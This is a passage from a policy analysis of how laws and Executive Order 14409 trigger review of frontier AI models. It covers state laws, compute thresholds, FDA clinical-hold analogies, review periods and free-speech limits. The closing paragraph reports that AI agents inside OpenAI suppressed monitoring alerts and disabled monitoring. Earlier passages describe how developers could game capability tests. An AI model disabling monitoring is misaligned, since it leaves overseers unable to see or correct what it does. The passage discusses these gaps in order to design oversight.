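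The California law also requires a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework describing how it reviews risk when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer decides what "extensively" means. It sends summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

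The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of deployment, including the exception for evaluation. It also has a much broader trigger, under which a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This covers internal use from the start of development. But the filing is one of the law's lightest duties, since the statement need only contain names, addresses, owners and contact details. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

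Illinois joined them in July 2026 with a law that closely follows their definitions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law over the year, but nobody has to clear a particular model before its release.

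*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to policies that may not work. A definition of deployment that misses staff use is tolerable in such a law because the separate quarterly summaries still provide some information about that use. A legislature that copied only the definition into an approval regime would lose those summaries and leave staff use unregulated.

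The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which Kwon and Casper criticised for overlooking internal systems, looks more like an approval regime, but it gives the Department of Energy no power to refuse clearance. Under the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), nobody could deploy an advanced system without taking part in the department's testing programme and handing over code, training data or weights on request. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the system even if the report was alarming.

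The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This clearly excludes use by the developer's own staff. Whether it covers API access is less clear, because a model behind an API stays on the developer's servers. The words "sell, or otherwise provide access" suggest that the sponsors meant to include it, but a drafter who reuses the definition should mention API access explicitly.

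The bill is broader in one respect than Kwon and Casper's reading. Every covered developer has a duty to participate, and that term includes a company starting a training run for a system intended for commerce. Daily fines apply to breaches of this duty as well as to unlawful deployment. The department could therefore demand information about a system that no outsider had used, but it could not stop the developer's staff from using it.

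| Rule | Event that triggers the main duty | Left outside | Approval or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Placing on the market or putting into service | Research and most pre-market testing | Mostly self-assessment; outside certification for some |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing on the market; a computing threshold for notification | Purely internal, non-essential use | Notification and risk duties, no approval |
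| China's interim measures | Offering a service to the public | Internal, research and non-public business use | Filing that operates as approval |
| California, New York and Illinois | Making the model available to a third party | Staff use, apart from risk reporting; outside evaluation | Disclosure |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Giving access outside the developer's custody | Staff use, apart from the duty to participate | Compulsory testing, no approval decision |

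### Executive Order 14409

The federal government tied its review to an event before public release, but made the review voluntary. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, President Trump rejected a draft in May 2026 that would have required a 90-day review before release. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

Under the White House order, officials first use a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides whether the model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so other dangers, such as a model's knowledge of biology, would not qualify it as a covered frontier model.

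The order then told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered model. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". It can also help the government choose which partners get early access, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

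News reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Under the order's text, the government gets access earlier, before the developer opens the model to selected partners, which is usually when outside use begins. This is a better trigger than public release for preventing partial implementation. But the order's literal wording would not cover a developer that skipped the partner stage and released directly to the public, and the order does not restrict staff use at all.

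Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines a trusted partner and sets no limit on how long "early" access can continue after the 30 days. The government and a developer could therefore keep a model within a chosen group indefinitely. An approval regime would need to set an end point for partner access, which could otherwise become the real launch.

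A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said the White House did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers.

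The known details come from unnamed people who had heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, companies or agencies would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who had access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's staff, it is the nearest thing in American policy to an internal standstill, but if it applies to government staff, it guards against leaks of the developer's secrets, a precaution the order also calls for.

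Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This gives reviewers a model similar to the one customers will get. It also gives the developer's staff more time to work with earlier versions before any review starts.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that the plan exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. An approval regime with the same exemption would not review open releases, the only kind it could not reverse. The exemption may look harmless for now because, according to the article, open models did not yet match the best American systems.

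### Whether the voluntary framework is a licence

The argument that this is a licensing system rests on what the government did after the order. On 12 June, ten days after disclaiming any licensing requirement, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now in effect sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. On this view, what happened to Anthropic showed other developers that participation was "voluntary" in name only.

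Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion earlier. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the White House's intervention on Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. The government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship.

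The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the wording of the order supports this. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. It also suggests that large developers may be cooperating because they welcome an arrangement that they helped to write, that can give them the status of trusted insiders and that smaller rivals struggle to enter. If so, their cooperation doesn't prove that they were coerced.

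The administration has the better legal argument, because a developer that ignored the framework would not breach the order. But the critics are more convincing about how a leading company has to behave, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market would be reckless to launch over an official objection. The evidence is still thin. It consists mainly of one set of export controls and one request that OpenAI accepted, and it comes from a period when officials were still writing the framework.

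An informal licence is a poor substitute for a real one in preventing partial use. The developer may face the delay of an approval regime, but it has no defined standstill obligation. If its engineers use the model throughout the 30 days, outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken an understanding, and the government would have to use other powers to respond. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. The secrecy also prevents partners, employees and competitors from recognising and reporting a breach.

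### A capability threshold

The tests in California's SB 53 for reviewing the law's definitions also help to compare a threshold, first use and first outside access as triggers for approval. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to review those definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, how complicated that question is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

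A threshold based on what a model can do is tied directly to the danger, and it covers a powerful model whether the developer plans to sell it, share it or keep it. But developers may not know in advance whether they need approval, since they often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it adds to the uncertainty, because the developer has to ask the government whether the model crosses the threshold and nobody outside the government can check the answer.

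For this reason California, New York, Illinois and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill all use computing power as a substitute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts, and its suppliers' records can help confirm the figure. But the substitute is less accurate, because a more efficient company might reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation and escape the rule.

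A developer could also arrange its training to stay below the threshold. Suppose it trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses A's answers to train a smaller model B with 5 × 10^25. SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training run and any later modifications, but does not expressly count the computation that went into producing its training data. B could have much of A's ability and still fall below the threshold. A drafter can close this gap by counting the computation behind a model's synthetic training data, or by covering any model trained substantially on the outputs of a covered model.

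A developer could lower a model's score on a capability test by submitting an early, weaker version for classification, or by testing the model without the tools and prompts that bring out its best performance. The score would then be accurate for what was tested but not for the full system. The regulator therefore needs the power to run its own tests, and to repeat them after the developer changes the model or connects it to new tools.

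A threshold works best for defining which models need approval, with a separate event setting when the developer must have it. Even if the threshold is accurate, a model may cross it halfway through training, and the developer may not find out until weeks later. If crossing the threshold without approval were prohibited, the developer would be in breach before it could apply for approval. Executive Order 14409 uses the NSA's benchmark to determine which models are covered and partner access to set the timing.

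### First use by anyone

Of the possible triggers, first use best matches the ways early use can defeat a review. It covers activities that the American definitions of deployment leave out, including engineers' use of an unreleased model to write code, automated research, and the production of training data for a successor. It also covers companies that never intend to release anything.

"Use" is hard to define because a model runs constantly while its developer is still building it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces many answers, and the training software adjusts its weights based on how well each one scores. If every run counted as use, the developer would need approval before it had a finished model to submit. A workable rule would forbid using an unapproved model for anything except training or testing that same model. An exception for training any model would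 let the developer use the unapproved model to train the next one.

A developer could respond by describing ordinary work as testing. It might have 500 engineers "evaluate" a coding model by fixing the company's real software for three months. It might also have staff use a different version from the one under review, or move the work to another country. The EU's definition of "putting into service" refers to own use "in the Union", and New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A country whose developers have offices abroad would need to cover use by each developer's whole corporate group, wherever its staff work.

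SB 53's phrase "use it extensively internally" is the kind of vague minimum a drafter should avoid, because "extensively" could refer to the number of users or the amount of work. A small team can run a model on thousands of automated tasks, while many employees may use it only to edit emails. If the law exempts minor use, it should name the exempt uses or set limits that a regulator can measure.

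First use is the hardest event for outsiders to verify, because the evidence is mainly in the developer's own records. Requiring approval at that point would also create more work for the regulator. A company might release four models a year but let staff try 40 versions. If each version needed its own approval, the regulator would either delay ordinary research or approve versions too quickly to examine them. The threshold can exclude some versions, and so can a rule that treats close variants as one model.

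No trigger based on use can prevent theft of the weights, which needs separate security duties from the start of training.

### First outside access

First outside access is the easiest event to detect. It involves another party who can give evidence and who normally has a contract, an account and bills. The developer also knows in advance when it will happen. If the statute refers to any third party, rather than to "the public" or "the market", the trigger covers private pilots and paid APIs as well as the public launch. These advantages probably explain why California's definition has spread to New York and Illinois, and almost unchanged to the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

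Requiring approval only when outsiders get access to a model misses everything the developer does with the model itself. The exemption for testing can also be stretched. SB 53 excludes access for the "primary purpose" of evaluation, so a bank could use an unreleased model for its daily work, send the developer a monthly list of faults, and say that evaluation was the primary purpose. An approval regime could close this gap by applying the "exclusively" standard from *Altice* to outside testers too.

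A developer might also avoid review by placing a new model with a sister company that runs a search engine or a hospital chain and calling this internal use. SB 53 defines affiliates to add up a group's revenue, but does not specify whether an affiliate is a "third party". Treating every affiliate as a third party would cause problems too, because a group may keep its research staff and its computing operations in separate companies. A drafter could treat affiliates that help build or test the model as part of the developer, and count access by any other affiliate as outside access.

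The most difficult case is a developer that sells the model's work without giving customers access to the model. A client sends in a legal dispute or a software project, the developer's staff run it through the unreleased model, and the client receives the finished product. This may not meet California's definition of deployment because the client never has access to the model. The EU's preamble handles this better because it withholds the internal-use exemption when the internal process is essential to a service for others. An approval statute could similarly treat using the model to do work for an outsider as outside access.

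### A combined trigger

A regime meant to control internal risks should use a threshold to determine which models need approval, and the standstill should start at first use. The core prohibition could be that, until the regulator has cleared a covered model, the developer may not use it or let anyone else use it, except to train or test that model. Coverage could depend at first on computing power, and the regulator could add a model below the threshold if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. The developer would then know before training whether it will probably need approval, and the regulator would not have to rely on computing power alone to judge danger.

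Outside access could still require a separate approval. A regulator might conclude that 200 trained employees can use a model safely under close monitoring, yet have good reason to refuse an API open to any paying customer. Separate approvals also let the regulator learn from staff use before deciding on outside access. But two approvals take longer than one, and if approval for staff use becomes a formality, the developer will get the benefits of early use with the regulator's permission.

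Some legislatures will not accept a rule that restricts what a company does internally before it has sold anything. They can still improve on the existing definitions by requiring approval before the first partner gets access to the model, before the developer uses it to perform services for others, and before the weights are published. The developer's own staff could still use the model throughout the review, so the legislature should not present such a rule as protection against risks that arise inside the company.

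## Setting the review period and the power to extend it

The developer needs to know when a standstill will end. A regulator with no time limit could keep a model out of use indefinitely without ever having to justify a refusal, but one with too little time might clear a model it had barely tested. US drug law is a useful guide because the FDA also has to decide quickly whether to allow limited use of a product that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

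### The 30-day rule for clinical trials

Before testing an unapproved drug in people, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under Part 312 of the FDA's regulations, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can let the trial begin sooner. Until the application takes effect, investigators may not give the drug to anyone.

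If the FDA does nothing, the sponsor can start the trial, an arrangement known as default clearance. But to sell the drug, the sponsor needs a separate approval that the FDA must expressly grant.

The FDA can put a first trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading or incomplete. It can also do so if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks. It can put later trials on hold for any of these reasons, or if the plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives typical reasons for a hold, such as animal data that don't support the proposed dose, or a plan to dose everyone at once with a drug that might cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

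A short deadline is workable because the FDA can impose a hold for insufficient information. If the application still has a serious gap on day 29, the FDA can impose the hold without proving that the drug is dangerous.

The FDA normally tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. A division director can then impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. When the FDA wrote these powers into its regulations in 1987, commenters objected to both the grounds for a hold and the procedure, according to the preamble in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

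A full clinical hold stops all the work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it. Under a partial hold, a sponsor may be able to continue dosing patients already enrolled, according to *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the National Institutes of Health. Bioprocess Online (2023) reports that full holds are more likely for a first application, and partial holds are more likely when a program has several trials running and the FDA has concerns about one of them.

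When the FDA puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor can't enrol new patients. Patients already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to customers, ending access when the hold begins except for named users who would be in danger without it.

A trial that the FDA has never objected to can proceed without a reply from the agency. To get a hold lifted, however, the sponsor must send a complete response to the problems the FDA identified, and the trial can resume only once the FDA tells the sponsor that it may. The FDA has 30 days to reply in writing, but the hold stays in place if it misses this deadline.

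A sponsor that disagrees can ask the FDA to reconsider. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA can make the application inactive, and the sponsor has to submit a new plan and wait another 30 days before resuming. The FDA can also terminate an application. It usually has to propose this first and give the sponsor 30 days to respond, but if continuing would put people in immediate and substantial danger, it can act at once and hold a hearing afterward.

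### How often the FDA stops a trial

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research received 1,410 first applications and placed 125 of them (8.9 per cent) on hold within 30 days. The count covers every first application that year, so it has no sampling error, but it is 13 years old. Manufacturing and product quality were the most common reasons for a hold, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then toxicology. There was no substantial difference between commercial and research sponsors, or between rare and common diseases. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

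Other counts suggest that the hold rate depends heavily on the type of product. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, describes an FDA analysis of cancer products with applications submitted between 2014 and 2017. Two thirds of the holds in that analysis came before the first trial had begun, usually over safety, dosing or who could take part. MasterControl, a software vendor, gives a much higher rate for cell and gene therapies.

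| Applications | Period | Total | Placed on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applications to the FDA's drug center | Fiscal year 2013 | 1,410 | 125 (8.9 per cent) within 30 days |
| Cancer products | 2014–2017 | 956 | 75 (7.8 per cent) |
| Cell and gene therapies | 2021–2023 | 585 | About one in five within 30 days |

Clinical Leader (2024) cites an analysis in which cell and gene therapies made up 40 per cent of all holds but only 2 per cent of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because that registry also lists foreign trials and studies that don't involve drugs. Still, the FDA seems to put trials of newer kinds of treatment on hold more often. An AI regulator should probably expect a hold rate closer to one in five than one in eleven, at least in its first years, because it would be reviewing unfamiliar systems against new standards.

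The total number of holds has also grown. According to a Wall Street Journal count cited by Awesome Capital, the FDA imposed an average of 557 holds a year from 2011 to 2016, 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022. Holds rose by 66 per cent between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43 per cent, so the growth in applications explains only part of the increase. These totals can't be compared directly with the 125 holds in 2013, because they include trials that were already running. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that by 2023 holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high, while those on gene and cell therapies had fallen. It also mentions a year-long hold on a gene therapy from bluebird bio.

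Many of these delays look avoidable. *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, by Lavoie, Fiorentino and colleagues, reviewed the FDA's hold letters for cell and gene therapies and found that similar deficiencies recurred across applications. The FDA later ran a pilot program on such holds in 2023 and 2024. According to Inside Health Policy, *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, concluded that the pilot had reduced holds. Its authors were current and former FDA officials judging their own agency's program, so the result needs some caution.

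These figures don't measure how often the FDA allows a trial it should have stopped. A hold rate of 9 per cent could mean that most sponsors prepare well or that reviewers miss problems. An AI regulator should record what happens after it clears a model as well as how many models it stops.

### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the FDA lost many of its staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Default clearance is risky for a short-staffed agency because the 30 days run out whether or not anyone has had time to read the application. The agency can reduce that risk by imposing more holds, but its staff shortage then delays sponsors.

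The FDA has kept the 30-day period and is trying to improve the steps that come before it. In June 2026, its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) proposed that sponsors work with qualified research institutions, such as academic medical centers, on their first application. The agency would review each part as it was ready. The 30 days would start only when the last part arrived, but by then the agency would have seen most of the evidence and might clear the trial early. The institutions would only advise, and the FDA would still decide whether to put a trial on hold.

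The FDA settled the design in September and took applications until the end of October (FDA, 2026). Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, pointed out that some of the largest savings may come from work outside the review, such as ethics approval and hospital contracts, which sponsors could finish during the review. Wicks also asked how far sponsors can rely on early feedback, which is generally not binding, although officials have said they intend to "stay true" to it.

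In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research opposed the plan as proposed but accepted that collaboration could improve applications. One danger is that the FDA expects sponsors to pay the institutions directly after the pilot, so an institution that depends on those fees has a reason to be encouraging.

The FDA's explanation for the reform is also relevant to AI. Karim Mikhail, a senior official, wrote in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors who are unsure what the agency wants, and who fear a hold, routinely submit too much data. In June the FDA clarified which manufacturing data a first trial needs, and FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that this can save companies 6 to 12 months. If that is right, unclear requirements were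 delaying some sponsors far longer than the 30-day review. An AI regulator that wants to shorten the wait should start by publishing exactly what a developer must submit.

### Starting and pausing the clock

The FDA can start the 30 days when an application arrives because its reviewers mainly read documents, but an AI regulator has to run the model. A developer could file its paperwork on 1 March but not give testers a working account until 20 March, or allow them so few requests a day that they can't finish. The period should start when the regulator has the version the developer intends to use and its tools, enough capacity to test it, and the developer's own results.

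The regulator could then have five days to list anything missing from the submission. If it listed nothing in that time, the submission would count as complete. Without such a limit, arguments about completeness could extend the review without anyone having to justify the extension.

Rolling review could work for AI too. The regulator could agree on test methods and inspect security during training, leaving the final period for reviewing the finished model. But it should be careful about which early decisions it commits to. An agreed test method can remain valid for months, whereas a finding that an early version can't write working attack code may be out of date after another week of training.

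Under the FDA's rules, asking the sponsor a question doesn't pause the review period. Such communications are advisory unless they come with a hold. Sponsors still have good reason to answer quickly, because a question left unanswered on day 25 can lead the FDA to impose a hold on day 30.

Merger law gives reviewers more control over time. US agencies can make a "second request" for information during the first waiting period, and in most deals the companies then cannot close until 30 days after they comply. In the EU, the Commission can suspend its deadline if it has to order a company to supply information that the company should have provided.

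Pausing an AI review for every question would let officials extend it indefinitely by asking more, but never pausing it would let a developer wait until the last afternoon to answer. A drafter could instead give the developer three days to answer and extend the deadline by any further delay, so that a reply after ten days would add seven days. The regulator could also have one extension of up to 30 days if it explained in writing what it still needed to find out. After that, it would have to clear the model or impose a hold and give its reasons.

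### When the deadline passes without a decision

Default clearance protects developers from a regulator that is slow, overworked or reluctant to take responsibility. It also saves effort on easy cases, so if nine in ten applications raise no serious concern, officials can concentrate on the tenth.

The weakness is that a missed deadline has the same effect as a favorable decision. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes six evaluators 30 days. Evenly spaced reviews would keep about ten evaluators busy at any time. But if three developers submitted in the same week, the regulator would need 18. With only ten, it would have to clear some models after a superficial review. Developers might time their submissions to coincide.

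Default refusal prevents such accidental clearances, but it makes delay too easy. An official may lose their job for clearing a dangerous model but will probably face only complaints for leaving a safe one waiting. If silence counts as refusal, a cautious official never has to give a written reason that a court could examine.

The FDA's combination seems better than either rule alone. An AI statute could let a developer begin limited uses if the regulator doesn't respond within the review period, provided the developer can later stop them under a plan it has already submitted. A small pilot whose outputs stay out of other systems might qualify. The developer should need express approval for steps that a later refusal can't reverse, such as publishing the weights or using the model to build a successor. It should also need express approval for general release, as the FDA requires before a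 drug goes on sale. Once the regulator has imposed a hold, only an express decision should lift it.

This arrangement works only if the regulator can impose a hold quickly and on modest evidence. If the regulator needed a court order or proof of danger, the 30 days would pass before it could act, and almost every system would be cleared by default.

### Thirty days, ninety days and the release cycle

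The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 was 90 days in the rejected draft, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction a minor win for the tech industry and said the two versions were otherwise much the same.

By mid-2026, 90 days was longer than a leading developer's product cycle. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 60 days. A 30-day review would delay each model by half that interval. With a 90-day review, the next model would be ready a month before the regulator finished reviewing the previous one, and the company would always have one or two models under review. Customers would be using older models than the company had available, and the regulator would often be studying a system that its developer no longer planned to sell.

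The comparison depends on which releases need review. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had agreed that the order was meant for large jumps in cyber capability, such as Mythos, not small updates such as the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. If so, reviews would be rarer and a longer review period would be easier to bear. But this is Sacks' account of the discussions, and the order contains no such limit.

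Sacks also argued that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases. That is plausible if the review runs while the developer prepares its launch. However, the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on which partners should get it, so the total wait could be much longer than 30 days even if the testing finished on time.

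Whether 30 days is enough depends on the tests. With more computing power, a regulator can run thousands of AI tests at once, while a drug trial has to wait for the human body to respond. Expert investigation is harder to speed up. David Rein's three-week investigation at Anthropic would have taken up most of a 30-day review. Tests of how a model behaves over weeks of continuous work also take weeks to run.

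An initial review period of 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, seems a reasonable starting point. The regulator could clear a minor update in a week and spend two months on a model with dangerous new abilities. A 90-day period for every model would mostly delay those that raise no concern, while 14 days would leave little time to investigate a surprising result. No study has measured how long a competent review of a frontier model takes, so a statute should let the regulator adjust the period, within limits, once it has data from its own reviews.

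### The cost of waiting and the risk of rushing

Delay harms more than the developer's sales. In drug development, Mikhail says a first-phase trial can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China, and that patients, investment and the FDA's influence move abroad as a result. The FDA's 30-day review can account for only a small part of that gap. A government should likewise find out how much delay an AI review causes before shortening the review.

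The harm to defenders is especially important for models with advanced cyber abilities, which a hospital's security team could use to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. BGR notes that the executive order directs officials to extend cybersecurity services, including covered models, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Yet the order's 30-day window, taken literally, could deny access to the security teams at Google and Microsoft, as well as independent evaluators such as METR. The government had already vetoed some expansions of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos.

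How much defenders lose by waiting for a review depends on what attackers can get. Suppose criminals will have an equally capable model 90 days after the developer finishes this one. Defenders would have a 90-day head start if they received the model immediately, 60 days after a 30-day review, and none after a 90-day review. If attackers have no comparable model and no prospect of getting one, defenders lose much less by waiting, since the flaws stay hidden from both sides for longer.

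A rushed review can also eliminate defenders' head start. If the regulator clears an API whose safeguards fail in the first week, attackers get the model at the same time as defenders, and they need to find only one unrepaired flaw. Even a careful launch to selected defenders carries some risk, because each additional organization creates another opportunity to steal an account or misuse the model.

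The best way to reduce this conflict is to give defenders early access while keeping the full review period for everyone else. The regulator could grant them an advance derogation, and could decide each request within a few days because it would be judging a small number of known users. A bank that wanted the same model to write marketing copy would have to wait until the review was complete.

Dean Ball raised a harder objection to the executive order when he asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They may be able to do very little if the government has no power to demand changes and no clear standard for refusal. Time spent on review is worthwhile only if the results can change what happens next.

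### A licence to publish as a prior restraint

A US approval regime could also face a challenge under the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks speech before it occurs, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterward. If publishing a model is speech, a law that forbids publication without a licence looks like a prior restraint.

Courts haven't settled whether publishing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that people write to train and run models, because engineers read and discuss them. They think weights are less likely to qualify, because weights are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court distinguished from readable source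 code in *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about encryption software. That case isn't binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Developers could reasonably reply that a language model's main function is to produce text, so it is hard to separate what it does from what it expresses. Users also have speech rights when they write with a model. Safety requirements might change what a model says on unrelated subjects, because training has poorly understood side effects. Mark and Scher accept that these arguments have some force and advise legislators to assume strong speech protection, so that the law survives if a court agrees with the developers.

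They distinguish a licensing system from a direct ban on publication. To justify a ban, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979, a court stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Predictions about what a future AI might do would rarely meet the Pentagon Papers test.

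A licensing system can be lawful on weaker evidence if it has procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. These four safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state system that required films to be licensed before they were shown.

If standards must be clear, the regulator could not keep its threshold for refusal secret. It could keep the tests confidential, but a developer should know which abilities or failures would lead to a hold. Prompt decisions require a fixed review period and a limit on extensions, so an open-ended wait would be the arrangement most vulnerable to legal challenge. Default clearance meets this requirement most easily, but default refusal could also work if a missed deadline counted as a formal refusal that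 the developer could immediately challenge in court. The court would also need to act quickly, because winning after a year would do little for a developer whose model was out of date in three months.

Drug law fits least well on the burden of proof. The FDA can stop a trial because the sponsor has supplied too little information, whereas under *Freedman* the censor had to justify the restraint. An AI statute could divide the burden. The developer would have to provide specified access and test results, and the regulator could refuse to start the review period without them. Once the submission was complete, the regulator would need evidence to refuse approval. The Constitution may not require the regulator to carry this burden. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for adult businesses, the leading opinion still required a prompt decision and prompt court review but did not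 make the city carry the burden of proof.

Some licensing systems need fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the rule applied regardless of what the event was about. The Court still expected adequate standards and effective court review. An AI regulator could argue that a test of whether a model escapes its test environment is similarly neutral, because it concerns what the model does. A test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend this way, because the result depends on the content of the model's text.

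If a court found the rule content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could do this for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on certain help to terrorist groups, including legal training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect loss of control to be harder to argue, because a court might consider it too speculative.

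The constitutional objection is strongest against a ban on publishing weights or offering a model to the public. It is weaker against a standstill on staff use, because a company that runs a model to repair its own software or train a successor is not publishing anything. The developer would find it harder to argue that the rule requires a licence to speak, though it could still argue that the rule interferes with research.

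## Setting rules for use inside the developer

A standstill that starts at first use applies to the developer's own employees, who run unreleased models for different purposes. A tester may be checking whether the model can attack a computer network, while a lawyer wants a contract summarised. A single rule on internal use would probably be too strict for the lawyer or too loose for the tester. At least four uses need separate rules, because each can cause harm in a different way before anyone outside the company has access.

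### Four kinds of internal use

In an evaluation, staff run the model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They often look for dangerous abilities, so they may switch off the safeguards that customers would get and give the model a practice target to attack. The main risk is that the model's actions affect computers outside the test.

Ordinary staff use covers drafting, analysis and coding in which an employee asks for something and checks the answer before acting on it. The check limits the damage from a bad answer, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee from using a model that never refuses requests to plan a theft or a cyberattack. Kwon and Casper point out that employees may also be able to change an internal system's instructions and its connections to other tools. An employee could make the system act harmfully, either deliberately or by accident with a badly written prompt.

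An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. Inside a developer, an agent may be able to edit company code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked its work. There is already some evidence of this risk in real use. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, the company may not find out what else they have done.

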